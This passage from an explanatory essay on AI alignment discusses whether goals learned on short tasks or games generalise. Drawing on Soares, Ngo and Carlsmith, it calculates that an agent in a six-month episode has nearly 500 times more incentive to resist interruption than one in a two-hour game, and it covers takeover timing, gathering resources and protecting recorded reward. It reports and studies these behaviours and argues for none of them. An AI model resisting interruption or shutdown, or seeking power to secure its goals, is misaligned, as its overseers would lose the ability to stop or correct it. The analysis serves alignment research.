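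One reader of Soares's post, reviewing it for a vote on the best posts of 2023, suggested other ways an AI could pursue long tasks without betraying its developers. It could want both to finish a task and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict, as many people do. Or its goal might not make betrayal look attractive in new situations. The reviewer voted against including the post, partly because Soares didn't discuss such possibilities.

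Ngo's argument is the most relevant to training on games. He expects developers won't be able to train AI systems on tasks as large or long as the ones they eventually want done, so training won't directly select for large goals. But he thinks goals learned on small tasks may grow, because a system's goals depend on its concepts, and concepts extend to new situations. People evolved in small groups, yet some try to influence the whole world. In one of his examples, which is close to self-play, agents that train against each other in a small domain might learn a goal of outcompeting each other and keep it when they operate on a much larger scale.

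This could not happen to AlphaZero, whose network has no concept of an opponent beyond the pieces on the other side. A language model trained on competitive games would already know about rivals, money and future contests, so AlphaZero's lack of wider ambition is little evidence about whether such a model would develop it. Ngo also expects developers to want goals to extend in this way, because they cannot train a model on years-long tasks such as running a company.

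### An episode that lasts for months

A time limit on a system's goals is reassuring only for plans that take longer than the limit to succeed. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that cares only about reward within its episode, at a time when an AI takeover would take at least six months to become possible. If its episodes are shorter than that, the system has no reason to take part in a takeover. He adds that this is less reassuring when episodes are longer. Developers may train on longer episodes to prepare systems for longer work.

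The robot that didn't want anyone to unplug it shows how quickly this changes. Suppose that there is a 0.1% chance of an interruption in each hour, that an interruption counts as a failure, and that the system would otherwise succeed 95% of the time. In a two-hour game, the chance of an interruption is about 0.2%, so preventing one is worth 0.002 × 0.95, or about 0.002 of a success. A six-month project has about 4,380 hours, and the chance that at least one interruption occurs is

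$$1 - 0.999^{4380} \approx 0.99 ,$$

so preventing interruptions is worth about 0.94 of a success. Both goals end with the episode, but the longer one gives the system nearly 500 times as much reason to resist.

Gathering resources follows the same pattern. Suppose a tool takes an hour to build and speeds up the remaining work by a tenth. Building it wastes time in a two-hour task but saves about 18 days in a six-month project. Almost everything on Omohundro's list of drives could be worth the effort within six months.

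An episode of several months is still bounded by definition, but at that length the time limit does little to make the system safe, and other limits matter more. Carlsmith compares making as many paperclips as possible with making between three and five before 5 pm. The second goal limits the amount as well as the time, so a system could achieve almost all of it without doing anything drastic. Winning a game of chess is also limited in amount, since no result is better than +1. "Earn as much as you can by December" has a deadline but no upper limit. Treating an interruption as neutral, like a void game, also works as well over six months as over two hours.

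Carlsmith points out that developers sometimes change rewards after an episode has ended. A system that cared about its recorded reward would then have a reason to protect the record long after the task was over.

Most agents that work for months will probably have trained on much shorter episodes, and developers won't be able to tell from the length of those episodes whether such an agent stops pursuing its goal when a project ends. They would have to test for that, for example by giving the agent chances to neglect its current project to benefit the next one. AlphaZero's developers never needed such a test, because its search could represent only the current game.
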